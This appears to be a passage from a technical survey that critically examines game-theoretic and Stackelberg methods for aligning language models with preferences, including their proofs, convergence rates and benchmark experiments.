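The trained policy π and the price γ maximise the objective, while the rival ν and the table P minimise it. In the exact problem, γ is chosen after ν. In the proxy, γ is fixed together with π, before ν and P are chosen. (The order of moves also matters in leader-follower games; see "What changes when one player moves first?") Fixing γ earlier can only lower the value, so the proxy gives a lower bound on the policy's worst case, apart from a small truncation discussed below.

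For the standard theory to apply, the payoff must be convex in the rival and the table jointly. Suppose the rival's probabilities change by a total of u and the table by a Euclidean distance of v. The two penalties add at least βu²/2 + 2γv² of curvature, and the interaction between rival and table can remove up to uv. The curvature is at least 2√(βγ)·uv, so it suffices that

βγ ≥ 1/4.

The algorithm therefore has to keep γ above some γ_min ≥ 1/(4β), even when a smaller value would be correct. The paper bounds the resulting error by b·γ_min, where b is the radius. At β = 0.05, γ_min is at least 5, so for a radius of 0.1 the bound is at least 0.5.

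An error of 0.5 makes the guarantee empty, because the untrained reference policy already meets it. The reference policy has a value of at least zero, and the best robust value is at most 0.5 because the adversary could leave the table unchanged.

A more useful comparison is with the ordinary regularised equilibrium, computed from the estimated table without hedging. No table within the radius can change a win rate by more than √(b/2), so this equilibrium is already within √(b/2) of the best robust value. At β = 0.05, the two bounds are as follows.

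| Radius b | Smallest error bound for the proxy, b/(4β) | Bound for the ordinary equilibrium, √(b/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.022 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.071 |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.32 |

The proxy has the better guarantee only when b is below 8β², and this threshold shrinks quickly as β falls.

The proxy error remains, because the paper's extra condition for removing it can't hold as stated. The condition requires that, for every pair of policies, the penalty weight that best enforces the limit lies in the algorithm's allowed range. But if both players use the reference policy, each wins half the time under every table, so the best weight is zero, which is below γ_min.

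### The averaged rate

The algorithm applies optimistic updates to all four players and returns the average of their choices. To keep the gradients bounded, it confines every win rate in the table to the interval from δ to 1 − δ, which costs at most δ in value. For a fixed δ, the proxy's duality gap shrinks like 1/T. The constant grows like 1/δ, however, and balancing the two errors gives δ of order 1/√T. The averaged policy is then within order

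1/√T + b·γ_min

of the best robust value. The constant also contains exp(1/β) divided by the smallest probability in the reference policy. With three equally likely responses and β = 0.05, the bound takes more than 25 billion rounds to bring the proxy's gap down to 0.05. ONPO's bound, for a known table, was only a few hundred rounds with 1,000 responses.

### Robust Nash Alignment in experiments

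None of the paper's experiments tests these guarantees. The smallest experiment uses 60 artificial games with three responses in a cycle, where one winning margin is 1.5 to 4 points and the others are 25 to 40. At β = 0.05 and a radius of 0.2, the worst-case value was 0.032 below the best possible for the ordinary equilibrium and 0.0014 below for the robust policy. This experiment solved the adversary's problem exactly instead of using the proxy, so it shows how much robustness can help but not whether the proxy achieves that gain.

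The same games show that hedging too much can make the worst case worse. When the true uncertainty had a radius of only 0.05, policies trained for a radius of 0.2 or 0.4 did worse in the worst case, on average, than the ordinary equilibrium. The policy trained for 0.4 did worse on all 60 prompts. Choosing a large radius is therefore not always safe when the true one is unknown.

The next test used eight candidate continuations for each of 8,000 film-review prompts and a preference table averaged over three groups of simulated raters. At β = 0.01, the robust policy won or tied against the ordinary one on 77% to 99% of randomly perturbed tables, depending on the radii. These figures are hard to interpret because ties count as wins, so two identical policies would score 100%. That may be why the smallest training radius scored highest.

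For free text, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to summarise Reddit posts, and three language models that had played no part in training judged the results. The robust model beat a Nash-MD baseline in five of six comparisons, with win rates of 58% to 73%, and tied in the sixth. This is a fair test of robustness to new raters because the judges' preferences differ from the training table. But some of the gain may come from training against a stronger opponent, since the robust method trains a separate model for that role, whereas the baseline uses a mixture of the current and reference policies.

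### Risk-sensitive games

Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, hedge by changing how each player scores a response, without adding an adversary that has its own budget. A response that wins 50% of the time against each of two equally common opponents has the same average as one that wins 90% against one and 10% against the other. A risk measure that counts only the worse half of outcomes gives the first response 50% and the second 10%.

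Such scores no longer sum to a constant between the players, but Horwitz and colleagues show that self-play with a single policy still works for convex risk measures, because adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the score. The game has a unique equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy. With exact payoffs, an extragradient method converges to it at a last-iterate rate of (1 − ημ)^t after t steps, where μ = β − 2λ̄ and λ̄ reflects the strength of the risk adjustment. At β = 0.05, λ̄ must stay below 0.025 for this rate to apply, and convergence slows as λ̄ approaches that limit.

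The error from a fixed dataset of n comparisons shrinks like 1/n, as in the ordinary penalised game, with a constant that grows with risk sensitivity. In language-model experiments, Horwitz and colleagues found better safety win rates and no statistically significant drop in ordinary win rates, which they describe as robustness without a loss of performance. But the risk-sensitive equilibrium is a different policy from the ordinary equilibrium, so its penalised duality gap under the average win rate can't be smaller than the ordinary equilibrium's.

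## What changes when one player moves first?

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a choice and a follower responds after seeing it. In preference optimisation, the leader is the policy being trained, and the follower may be a second policy, a reward model or the data.

The effect of moving first depends on how much the follower sees. If the follower sees only the leader's probabilities, moving first does not hurt the leader in the preference game, because the Nash policy wins at least half the time against any reply. If the follower sees the leader's actual response, randomising no longer protects the leader. In the 0.75 cycle, the follower answers A with C, B with A and C with B, and wins 75% of the time whatever the leader does.

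The leader's best option is then the response with the narrowest worst defeat:

max over y, min over y′, of P(y ≻ y′).

In the 0.75 cycle, all three responses have the same worst win rate. Suppose instead that 40% of raters rank A first, then B, then C, while 35% rank them B, C, A and 25% rank them C, A, B. The worst win rates are then 40% for A, 35% for B and 25% for C, so the leader always answers A. The Nash policy mixes A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3.

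Voting theorists call this the minimax or Simpson-Kramer rule, and it isn't Smith consistent. Suppose we add a response D to the 0.75 cycle, and D loses to each of A, B and C 55% of the time. D's worst win rate is 45%, while A, B and C each have a worst win rate of 25%. The leader therefore always gives D, which loses to every other response, but the Nash policy never gives D.

### A follower that sees the response

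Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, train both roles. The leader π answers the prompt, and the follower ω(y′|x,y) sees the prompt and the leader's response y before it gives its own response y′. Leaving out x, the objective is

max over π, min over ω, of E[P(y ≻ y′) + β_F KL(ω(·|y) ‖ ω_ref(·|y))] − β_L KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where each player has its own penalty weight and reference policy. Without penalties, some solution is deterministic. With both penalties positive and reference policies that give every response some probability, the solution is unique for any preference table.

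For each y, the follower faces an ordinary KL-penalised problem with a fixed reward, so its best reply is

ω*(y′|y) ∝ ω_ref(y′|y) exp(P(y′ ≻ y)/β_F).

Unlike in the simultaneous game, the other player's policy doesn't appear in this formula, so we can compute the follower first, then the value of each response to the leader,

v(y) = 1 − β_F log Σ ω_ref(y′|y) exp(P(y′ ≻ y)/β_F),

and finally the leader's policy, π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(v(y)/β_L).

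The appendix of Pásztor and colleagues uses the leader's win rate against ω* in place of v(y), which leaves out the follower's penalty. In the 0.75 cycle, with the 80/10/10 reference policy for both players and both penalties at 0.1, the printed formula gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.90, 0.04 and 0.06, but the policy that maximises the stated objective gives them 0.83, 0.02 and 0.15. Existence and uniqueness hold in both cases.

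### What is proved about the gradient method

Pásztor and colleagues' algorithm, StackelbergGDA, simultaneously takes a gradient step up for the leader's policy π and a gradient step down for the follower's policy ω. The follower's step is larger, so the follower stays close to its best reply while the leader moves slowly. Because the objective is concave in π and convex in ω, they use a known theorem to conclude that the averaged policies come within ε of the equilibrium after about 1/ε² steps. The theorem requires bounded gradients, but the gradient of a KL penalty is unbounded as a probability approaches zero, so the theorem applies only if the probabilities stay away from zero.

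They leave open whether the final policies converge. They attribute the difficulty to the KL divergence not being strongly convex in the Euclidean norm, but it is, because its second derivatives, 1/π(y), are at least 1. One real obstacle is that the gradients are unbounded. Another is that the objective weights the follower's penalty after a response y by π(y), the probability that the leader gives y. When the leader rarely gives a response, the objective therefore has hardly any curvature in the follower's replies to it, and the follower hardly learns how to reply.

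In practice, one language model plays both roles. When it plays the follower, its prompt includes the first answer and an instruction to improve it. The averaged guarantee doesn't cover this neural version.

### Does a second answer help the user?

Pásztor and colleagues see the follower mainly as a way to refine answers after training. Suppose the three types of rater above are equally common, and a user keeps asking until their favourite response appears. Independent draws from the Nash policy produce it within two tries 56% of the time and within three tries 70% of the time. A leader that picks at random and a follower that steps round the cycle produce it within two tries 67% of the time and always within three. But drawing from the Nash policy without repeats does equally well, so the gain comes from not repeating an answer.

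Without a cycle in the preferences, the follower may not explore at all. In the earlier 51:49 case, the leader gives the response the majority prefers. The follower's best reply is to repeat it, which ties, so the other 49% still never see the response they want.

The follower's answer can beat the leader's and still lose to other answers. In the 40/35/25 population, the leader answers A and the follower replies with C, which beats A 60% of the time but loses to B 75% of the time. A user who receives only the follower's answer therefore gets a more exploitable policy than the leader's.

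Results seem to be more favourable with real preferences. Pásztor and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on prompts from HelpSteer2 and scored responses with a preference model. The leader tied with a Nash-MD policy at 50.3%, while the follower beat that policy 59.4% of the time and its own leader 60.5% of the time. The follower uses a second generation, so a fairer comparison is with a Nash-MD policy that also revises its answers. That policy's revisions beat its first answers only 49.3% of the time, which suggests that training for revision matters.

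A larger test started from an eight-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 judge compares answers with a fixed set, the leader had a length-adjusted win rate of 35.0% and the follower 44.6%, compared with 33.4% for a DPO model from the same starting point. However, the follower obeyed checkable instructions less often than the starting model (61.9% against 67.5%).

### When the follower shifts the data

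*Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a single policy as the leader and lets the follower perturb the preference data. For each comparison, the policy implies a reward gap ξ between the preferred and the rejected response, which is the quantity inside the DPO loss. The follower may move these gaps by an average distance of at most b (a Wasserstein ball of radius b). The leader maximises the average of log σ(ξ) under the worst such shift. This method, called SGPO, differs from the KL-based robust methods because its follower can create gaps that do not occur in the data.

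The existence theorem assumes a compact policy class and implied rewards that vary continuously with the policy. Under these conditions, the leader has an optimal policy. The theorem also states that a worst-case distribution exists, but this is false when gaps are unbounded. The slope of log σ is always below 1 but approaches 1 for very negative gaps, so the follower can always do better by moving fewer comparisons further. It can lower the leader's payoff by an amount arbitrarily close to b, but never by b itself. Clipping the gaps to a fixed interval, as the practical algorithm does, ensures that a worst-case distribution exists.

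According to the convergence theorem, alternating updates that start near the solution converge to it linearly if the leader's objective is strongly concave there and each step is penalised for moving far from the last policy. However, the proof wrongly treats the two updates it compares as penalised around the same point, when one starts from the current policy and the other from the solution. This makes a heavier penalty appear to speed up convergence, even though it shortens every step.

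### Does SGPO have a better bound than DPO?

Chu and colleagues show that SGPO's regret is at most 2b for any distribution within b of the gaps its policy implies. They show that DPO's regret is at least δ − 2b, where δ is the distance between DPO's gaps and the new distribution. They conclude that SGPO's regret can be lower than DPO's by a factor of δ/(2b) − 1.

These bounds apply under different conditions. The SGPO bound covers shifts of at most b, while the DPO bound is informative only for shifts above 2b. The DPO proof also assumes that two particular policies imply nearly the same gaps, which the SGPO bound does not require.

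A lemma in the same paper settles the comparison. With unrestricted gaps, the worst-case value is exactly

(average of log σ(ξ) over the data) − b.

The first term is DPO's objective, and b is the same for every policy, so SGPO and DPO have the same optimal policies. Any distribution that the 2b bound covers is therefore within b of DPO's gaps. For such a distribution, the lower bound on DPO's regret is at most −b, so it is uninformative.

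The definition of regret is another problem. The payoff averages log σ(ξ) over a given distribution of gaps, and once that distribution is fixed, the policy no longer affects the payoff, so every policy has zero regret. The proof of the lower bound also doesn't reach its conclusion, because its inequalities contain −2δ but its last line has +δ. The theory therefore gives no reason to prefer SGPO to DPO.

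The practical algorithm, SSAPO, adds clipping, a piecewise-linear approximation of the loss and a loop in which the model labels its own responses. In the printed pseudocode, each comparison's weight is a sum constrained to equal 1. The update is therefore ordinary DPO on self-labelled data, unless one adds an optional term that pulls gaps towards the follower's choices.

The experiments nevertheless showed a benefit. Starting from 2,000 human-labelled comparisons, a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model reached a length-adjusted win rate of 24.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 15.4% for an earlier self-labelling method and 19.8% for SSAPO with b = 0. The effect of b may be partly noise. When Chu and colleagues flipped a quarter of the seed labels, the Mistral model's win rate fell by 7 points, but a Llama model's rose from 33.3% to 43.7%. They attribute the rise to regularisation, but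 it could equally be due to large variation between runs.

### When the follower is a reward model

Cai and colleagues list two further leader-follower methods. STA-RLHF makes the language model the leader and the reward model the follower, and SPAC replaces nested updates with a single-timescale procedure. Retraining the reward model creates a difficulty that doesn't arise when the follower is a rival policy. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) derives the leader's full gradient when the reward model has a unique best fit to the data the policy generates. This gradient is the sum of the usual policy gradient and a second term for how a change in the policy changes the next reward model. Training that treats the reward model as fixed omits the second term.

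In the win-rate game, the second part is zero because the follower minimises the leader's payoff. At the follower's best reply, a small change in the follower has no first-order effect on that payoff. When the follower is a reward model, it minimises its prediction error instead, so the effect need not be zero.

### SMIDA and the game of disagreement

In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) use the leader-follower structure to look for mistakes in preference models. They train several preference models on separate data and measure the models' disagreement about a pair of responses by u(y,y′), the variance of their predicted win probabilities. The leader gives responses that keep disagreement low, and the follower sees each response and gives the reply that raises disagreement most. Pairs with high disagreement are candidates for human labels.

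Their algorithm, Stackelberg Mirror Descent-Ascent (SMIDA), works for any fixed payoff u. The follower's update is

ω_{t+1}(y′|y) ∝ ω_t(y′|y)^(1−η_F β_F) ω_ref(y′|y)^(η_F β_F) exp(η_F u(y,y′)),

and the leader makes the matching update against the follower's current penalised payoff. The theorem requires 0 < η_L β_L < η_F β_F ≤ 1, exact payoffs and tabular policies.

To see why the final policies converge, take the follower's error in log-probability after a response y. Each update multiplies it by 1 − η_F β_F, apart from a constant that normalisation removes, because the target ω* never moves. The error in the leader's payoffs shrinks at the same rate, and the leader then converges too. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the leader's KL error after t rounds is at most

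(1 − η_L β_L)^t · κ/((κ − 1)β_L), where κ = η_F β_F/(η_L β_L).

With u(y,y′) = P(y′ ≻ y), this is the game that Pásztor and colleagues study, so for exact updates the theorem answers their open question about the final policies. The neural version, DEEP-SMIDA, has no such proof.

In the experiments, another language model supplied the "true" preferences. The average of five preference models matched these preferences on 92.0% of the tenth of comparisons where the five disagreed least with each other, and on 59.4% of the tenth where they disagreed most. Disagreement is therefore a useful but rough sign of error. A threshold that flagged 10% of comparisons from untrained policies flagged 33.7% from the trained pair. Comparisons that were both flagged and wrong rose from 4.4% to 9.6% of all those generated.

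The result looks weaker if labels are the scarce resource, because the game makes flagged errors easier to generate but yields fewer of them per label. About 30% of the trained pair's flagged comparisons were errors, compared with about 44% for the untrained pair, inferred from its yields. Across all comparisons, flagged or not, the error rate was 19.4% for the trained pair and 34.3% for the untrained pair. Formenti and colleagues haven't yet tested whether retraining on the labelled errors improves the preference models.

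### Faster rates for an easier game

SMIDA's theoretical rate is faster than those for simultaneous play. With η_F β_F = 1 and η_L β_L = 0.5, the leader's error bound halves every round, so a hundredfold reduction takes seven rounds whatever β_L is. EGPO, even with the larger step size derived earlier, takes 26 rounds to achieve the same reduction at β = 0.1 and about 230 at β = 0.01.

The speed comes from the game rather than the algorithm. Given exact payoffs, the two closed-form solutions give the equilibrium without iteration. Even without penalties, we can find the leader's best response by reading the preference table once, whereas finding a Nash policy requires solving a linear program. But the follower needs a separate distribution for each response the leader could give. With 1,000 possible responses, that is a million probabilities per prompt.

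The faster bound also comes with a weaker guarantee. The Nash policy is guaranteed 50%, but the Stackelberg leader is guaranteed only the highest worst-case value that any single response can achieve, which is 25% in the cycle. The follower's guarantee applies only against the leader's answer that it is responding to.

The theory of simultaneous play also covers more of what happens in training, with results for noisy votes, some parameterised policies, fixed datasets and active exploration, all under restrictive assumptions. None of these Stackelberg papers bounds the number of comparisons needed. However, if every estimated win rate is within e of the truth, the unpenalised leader's worst-case win rate is within 2e of the best possible. Meeting that condition for free text would require accurate win rates against replies that nobody has sampled.

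## Do language-model experiments bear the theory out?

Researchers can compute a duality gap exactly only when there are few possible responses, so direct tests of the convergence theorems use small artificial games. For language models, researchers usually report win rates against a few chosen opponents, and these win rates are harder to relate to the theory.

### Games with a known equilibrium

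In small games, the algorithms mostly behave as the theorems predict. Liu and colleagues tested COMAL on a three-response game, where its duality gap fell to about 10⁻¹¹ within roughly 4,000 updates. INPO's gap settled at about 0.04, because INPO converges to the penalised equilibrium. The gaps of SPPO and iterative DPO never fell below 0.1.

Chen and colleagues ran optimistic multiplicative weights on a game whose responses form a cycle, each always beating the next, starting from a policy that nearly always gave the same response. The progress per round oscillated during the burn-in and then shrank by a nearly constant factor each round, as linear convergence requires. But this game's equilibrium gives every response positive probability, so the run doesn't test games in which some responses always lose.

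EGPO seems to converge at larger step sizes than its theorem allows. Zhou and colleagues tested it on random preference tables over ten responses, for which the theorem allows a step size η of at most 0.047 at β = 0.1. EGPO still converged linearly with η = 0.1. This fits the earlier argument that the limit on η need not shrink as the number of responses grows, though ten responses is a weak test. A version of Nash-MD that takes one policy-gradient step per round, instead of solving each update exactly, converged only when β was large.

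Training is less stable with neural policies. Tiapkin and colleagues generated games that no Bradley-Terry reward fits and trained neural policies on them with 25 random seeds. Nash Prox reached the lowest penalised shortfall, online DPO diverged, and EGPO's trial step was not enough to stabilise training. Every baseline's shortfall sometimes rose during training. Tiapkin and colleagues take this as evidence that plain self-play needs a minimum β, but a policy's shortfall can also rise for a while as it spirals inwards.

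### Head-to-head win rates

Three of the methods have also beaten their rivals in direct comparisons between language models.

| Method | Model and prompts | Judge | Win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO | Gemma-2 2B, PKU-SafeRLHF | Preference model used in training | 77% against the reference policy, 56–58% against mirror descent, 53–56% against Nash-MD, 51–53% against MPO |
| COMAL | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | Preference model used in training | 90% against the untrained model, 79% against DPO, 64% against INPO, 60% against iterative IPO |
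| COMAL | Qwen2.5-7B, UltraFeedback | Preference model used in training | At least 56.8% against every method compared |
| Nash Prox | Gemma-3-4B, RLHFlow | Separate model, Gemma-3-27B | 94% against the starting model, 56% against online IPO, 53% against online DPO |

EGPO and mirror descent used the same loss, sampler and β and differed only in the opponent, so comparing them is the cleanest test of EGPO's trial step. EGPO won, but the theory doesn't obviously predict a lead of this size. Both methods used β = 0.1, and in the tabular simulations they performed about equally well at the larger values of β.

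Zhou and colleagues trained each method once and evaluated ten responses to each of 100 prompts. The standard error of a win rate is at most 1.6 points if all 1,000 comparisons are independent, but it could be as high as 5 points if responses to the same prompt tend to win or lose together. EGPO's lead over MPO is too small to establish on this evidence.

The win rates also don't show whether EGPO or mirror descent is closer to the regularised equilibrium. Both methods target it, so they would tie if both had converged. But the win rates leave out the KL penalty, so a policy that has drifted further from the reference policy can beat the equilibrium.

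COMAL's lead over INPO is easier to connect to the theory. INPO keeps its reference policy fixed, so policies far from that reference can beat it. COMAL removes this restriction by resetting the reference. INPO loses 64.2% of its comparisons with COMAL, and the duality gap is twice the best opponent's margin over 50%, so INPO's gap is at least 0.28 under this preference model. The result doesn't give an upper bound on COMAL's gap. Testing INPO at several smaller values of β would help show whether the resets matter or whether weaker regularisation towards a fixed reference would work as well.

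The Nash Prox experiment benefits from using a judge that took no part in training. Its win rates have 99.9% confidence margins of about 1.7 percentage points, so Nash Prox's leads over both online methods are statistically clear. But online DPO, which diverged in the artificial game, beat online IPO here with a win rate of 52.8%, so its failure in that game predicted its performance on text poorly. Tiapkin and colleagues left out EGPO and Nash-MD because they estimated that the available implementations would need around 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration.

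### Direct Nash Optimization

*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) re-implemented the practical version of Direct Nash Optimization in experiments run in 2024. For each prompt, the current model writes five responses, and GPT-4o scores these and one response of its own from 0 to 6. The model then trains with the DPO loss on pairs whose scores differ enough, usually by at least two points.

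After three rounds of training on 63,967 UltraFeedback prompts, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B Instruct. GPT-4o was both the judge and the opponent. Offline DPO reached 37.0% and 7.1%, respectively.

These gains are large, but they provide little evidence about the theorem. In the theoretical method, the target probability for a pair is the logistic function of a difference in win rates, so the target can't exceed 73% without rescaling. The practical method instead treats the higher-scored response as the certain winner. In addition, the equilibrium guarantee applies to the average of all the policies, which Tsai and colleagues did not evaluate.

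GPT-4o's own responses seem to matter a great deal. In separate runs with Llama, removing them lowered the win rate from 43.9% to 37.0%, which is about the same as offline DPO's. The theory of the preference game does not require responses from a stronger model.

GPT-4o wrote these model answers, scored the training responses, judged the results and served as the opponent, so some of the gain may come from resembling GPT-4o. When open-weight models were the raters, the Llama model kept 62% of its gain and the Mistral model 82%, though GPT-4o was still the judge. Responses also grew much longer, from an average of 1,375 characters to 7,506 for Mistral. Tsai and colleagues trained each configuration only once and warn against reading much into differences of a few points.

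### The DENPO test

Nan and colleagues provide the most informative test, because they repeated each run and varied the step size. They compared DENPO, the practical version of ENPO, with INPO and XPO. They used each method to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds of 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts, with preferences from a Skywork reward model.

The table gives means and standard deviations over three runs. The AlpacaEval-2 columns show length-adjusted win rates under two judges. Arena-Hard is a win rate against an older GPT-4 model, and MT-Bench is a score out of ten.

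| Method | η | β | AlpacaEval-2, GPT-4o mini | AlpacaEval-2, GPT-4 Turbo | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 34.8% | 28.6% | 36.4% | 6.64 |
| XPO | – | – | 47.1% ± 1.5 | 40.8% ± 0.6 | 45.3% ± 2.6 | 6.91 |
| INPO (default) | 133 | 0.0025 | 53.7% ± 0.4 | 45.8% ± 0.5 | 50.8% ± 1.9 | 6.99 |
| INPO | 267 | 0.0025 | 52.1% ± 2.6 | 44.2% ± 1.8 | 48.6% ± 2.0 | 6.92 |
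| INPO | 533 | 0.00125 | 46.3% ± 2.9 | 39.6% ± 1.8 | 38.7% ± 2.4 | 6.47 |
| INPO | 1,067 | 0.0006 | 30.2% ± 2.4 | 26.8% ± 1.6 | 17.7% ± 5.4 | 5.38 |
| DENPO | 133 | 0.0025 | 52.0% ± 1.3 | 44.3% ± 0.8 | 50.7% ± 2.1 | 6.93 |
| DENPO | 267 | 0.0025 | 52.6% ± 3.1 | 45.5% ± 0.9 | 53.1% ± 2.2 | 6.97 |
| DENPO | 533 | 0.00125 | 57.6% ± 2.9 | 47.5% ± 2.1 | 51.4% ± 3.0 | 7.04 |
| DENPO | 1,067 | 0.0006 | 58.3% ± 1.0 | 47.9% ± 1.5 | 55.1% ± 2.2 | 7.04 |

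At the default step size, the two methods perform about equally well. As η grows, DENPO improves, while INPO gets worse and eventually falls below the untrained model. The gap between them at the largest step size is far too big to be noise. With each method at its best setting, DENPO beats INPO by 4.6 points under the first judge but by only 2.1 under the second, and the MT-Bench scores are indistinguishable.

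DENPO uses more compute per round than INPO, about 16 GPU-hours against 7. To compare them at similar compute, Nan and colleagues continued one INPO run for six rounds, which used 46 GPU-hours. Its AlpacaEval-2 score under the first judge peaked at 54.0% and then fell to 45.6%. The matching DENPO run scored 57.9% after 48 GPU-hours. However, DENPO ran for only three rounds, so it might also decline with longer training.

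### Which part of the theory does DENPO support?

The theorem about INPO predicts that it will fail to explore when good responses are rare enough, never sampling them and staying at the reference policy. In that case, INPO would have scored about the same as the untrained model. Instead, it improved by 19 points at the default step size and fell below its starting point at the largest, which looks like instability.

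The experiment therefore fits the part of the theory in which a supervised loss keeps each new policy close to the last one. It is much weaker evidence for exploration, because DENPO adds the supervised loss and an explorer together, and Nan and colleagues did not test them separately. Part of DENPO's improvement may also come from a weaker KL penalty, since β falls by a factor of four over the range of step sizes.

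DENPO's explorer is also very different from ENPO's. ENPO searches for a policy that would expose the largest remaining disagreement between candidate policies. DENPO replaces this search with a DPO loss on existing pairs, in which the "winner" is the response whose log-probability rose more (or fell less) in the latest update. If we solve the objective behind this loss exactly, the explorer is proportional to

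π_{t−1}(y) (π_t(y)/π_{t−1}(y))^(1/b),

where b is the weight of a KL penalty towards π_{t−1}. At b = 1 the explorer is simply the current policy, and at smaller b it exaggerates the latest change. It doesn't look for responses that both policies almost never give. In the three-response example where INPO gets stuck, nearly every pair would contain two copies of the common response, so this explorer would have nothing to learn from either.

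The step sizes are also far outside the range of the theorems. ENPO's theorem sets η to about 2β, which is 0.005 at the default β, but the experiment used 133. At η = 1,067, an exact update would multiply the odds of one response over another by about 43,000 for each percentage point of difference in their win rates. One pass of gradient training almost certainly changes the model far less, so η probably acts more as a measure of how strongly the loss pushes the model than as the step size in the theory.

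### Training preferences without cycles

The Skywork model gives each response a single score, as does GPT-4o in the Direct Nash Optimization study. These scores put the responses to a prompt in a fixed order, so preferences between them can't form a cycle. Without a KL penalty, the Nash policy is then the same as the reward-maximising policy.

Such experiments can still compare how stably methods train or how well they explore, but they can't test the main argument for the preference game, that it gives a better solution when no reward function fits the preferences. For example, INPO's lead over XPO in the DENPO study can't come from handling preference cycles, because the study had none. Tsai and colleagues also state that they did not test intransitive preferences.

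Zhou and colleagues trained against a preference model that reads both responses together, so it can in principle represent cyclic preferences. They describe its preferences as non-transitive because MPO did slightly worse than Nash-MD against the reference policy but beat Nash-MD head to head. But these results are transitive, since MPO beats Nash-MD and both beat the reference policy. The methods follow a consistent order across the whole table of win rates, with EGPO at the top.

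Even a cycle between policies wouldn't prove that the responses lack a reward. Suppose the response with the higher reward nearly always wins, and three policies choose at random from responses with these rewards:

- Policy 1: 2, 4 or 9
- Policy 2: 1, 6 or 8
- Policy 3: 3, 5 or 7

Policy 1 beats policy 2, policy 2 beats policy 3, and policy 3 beats policy 1, each in five of the nine possible pairings. But the responses are perfectly ordered, and the Nash policy always gives the one with reward 9. Testing whether the preferences themselves are cyclic requires comparing individual responses to the same prompt.

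### How often are real preferences cyclic?

Several of these papers cite classic studies of human choice by May (1954) and Tversky (1969) as evidence of intransitivity. Those studies predate language models, so they can't show how common cycles are among responses to a prompt. The HelpSteer analysis in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, discussed earlier, is more relevant. It found few cycles but many other departures from Bradley-Terry, though both counts partly reflect how the researchers built the preference tables.

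Measuring intransitivity takes more than counting cycles in a dataset, because votes can form cycles by chance. If three responses are equally good and each pair gets one vote, the votes form a cycle 25% of the time. With Bradley-Terry win rates of 75%, 75% and 90%, they still do so 11% of the time. When preferences are truly cyclic, with each response beating the next 75% of the time, the votes form a cycle only 44% of the time. A useful measurement therefore needs many votes on each pair.

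Model judges can also favour a response for its position. A judge that always picks the response it sees first would appear to have cyclic preferences if it saw the pairs as A–B, B–C and C–A. Averaging over both orders of each pair would remove this apparent cycle.

If cycles are rare, the game methods lose much of their advantage in solution quality, but not all of it. For instance, the bound on average utility applies even when a population's preferences contain no majority cycle. Preferences with few cycles can also violate the Bradley-Terry model.

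### What a benchmark win rate measures

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare a model with one fixed opponent, whereas the duality gap depends on the strongest possible opponent. If the benchmark opponent always answers B in the 0.75 cycle, a policy that always answers A scores 75% and the Nash policy scores 50%. Moving from "always A" towards equilibrium would therefore lower the benchmark score, even though "always A" loses to C 75% of the time.

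A score below 50% gives a lower bound on the duality gap. Before any length adjustment, the final Llama model in the study by Tsai and colleagues won 48.3% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, so its gap on those prompts is at least about 0.03 under that judge. The starting model won 35.5%, so its gap is at least 0.29. Both true gaps could be much larger, and a score above 50% gives no useful lower bound.

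The choice of opponent can also change which method looks better. Tsai and colleagues report these length-adjusted win rates for Llama:

| Policy | Against GPT-4o | Against GPT-4-0613 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 37.0% | 66.4% |
| Direct Nash Optimization, round 1 | 39.0% | 61.4% |
| Direct Nash Optimization, round 2 | 41.6% | 64.9% |
| Direct Nash Optimization, round 3 | 45.3% | 70.2% |

With the length adjustment, offline DPO scores lower than the first two rounds against one opponent and higher than them against the other. Without it, all three rounds beat offline DPO against both opponents. Scores also depend on the judge, with DENPO's best setting reaching 58.3% on AlpacaEval-2 under one judge and 47.9% under the other.

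High scores can even come from exploiting the judge. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zheng and colleagues in which a "model" that gave the same specially crafted response to every prompt reached 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

A more direct test would be to freeze the trained policy, train a new opponent to beat it, and report that opponent's win rate on fresh prompts. This would still give only a lower bound on the duality gap, because a better opponent might exist. But it could reveal weaknesses that an equilibrium policy should not have and that a fixed opponent may never expose.
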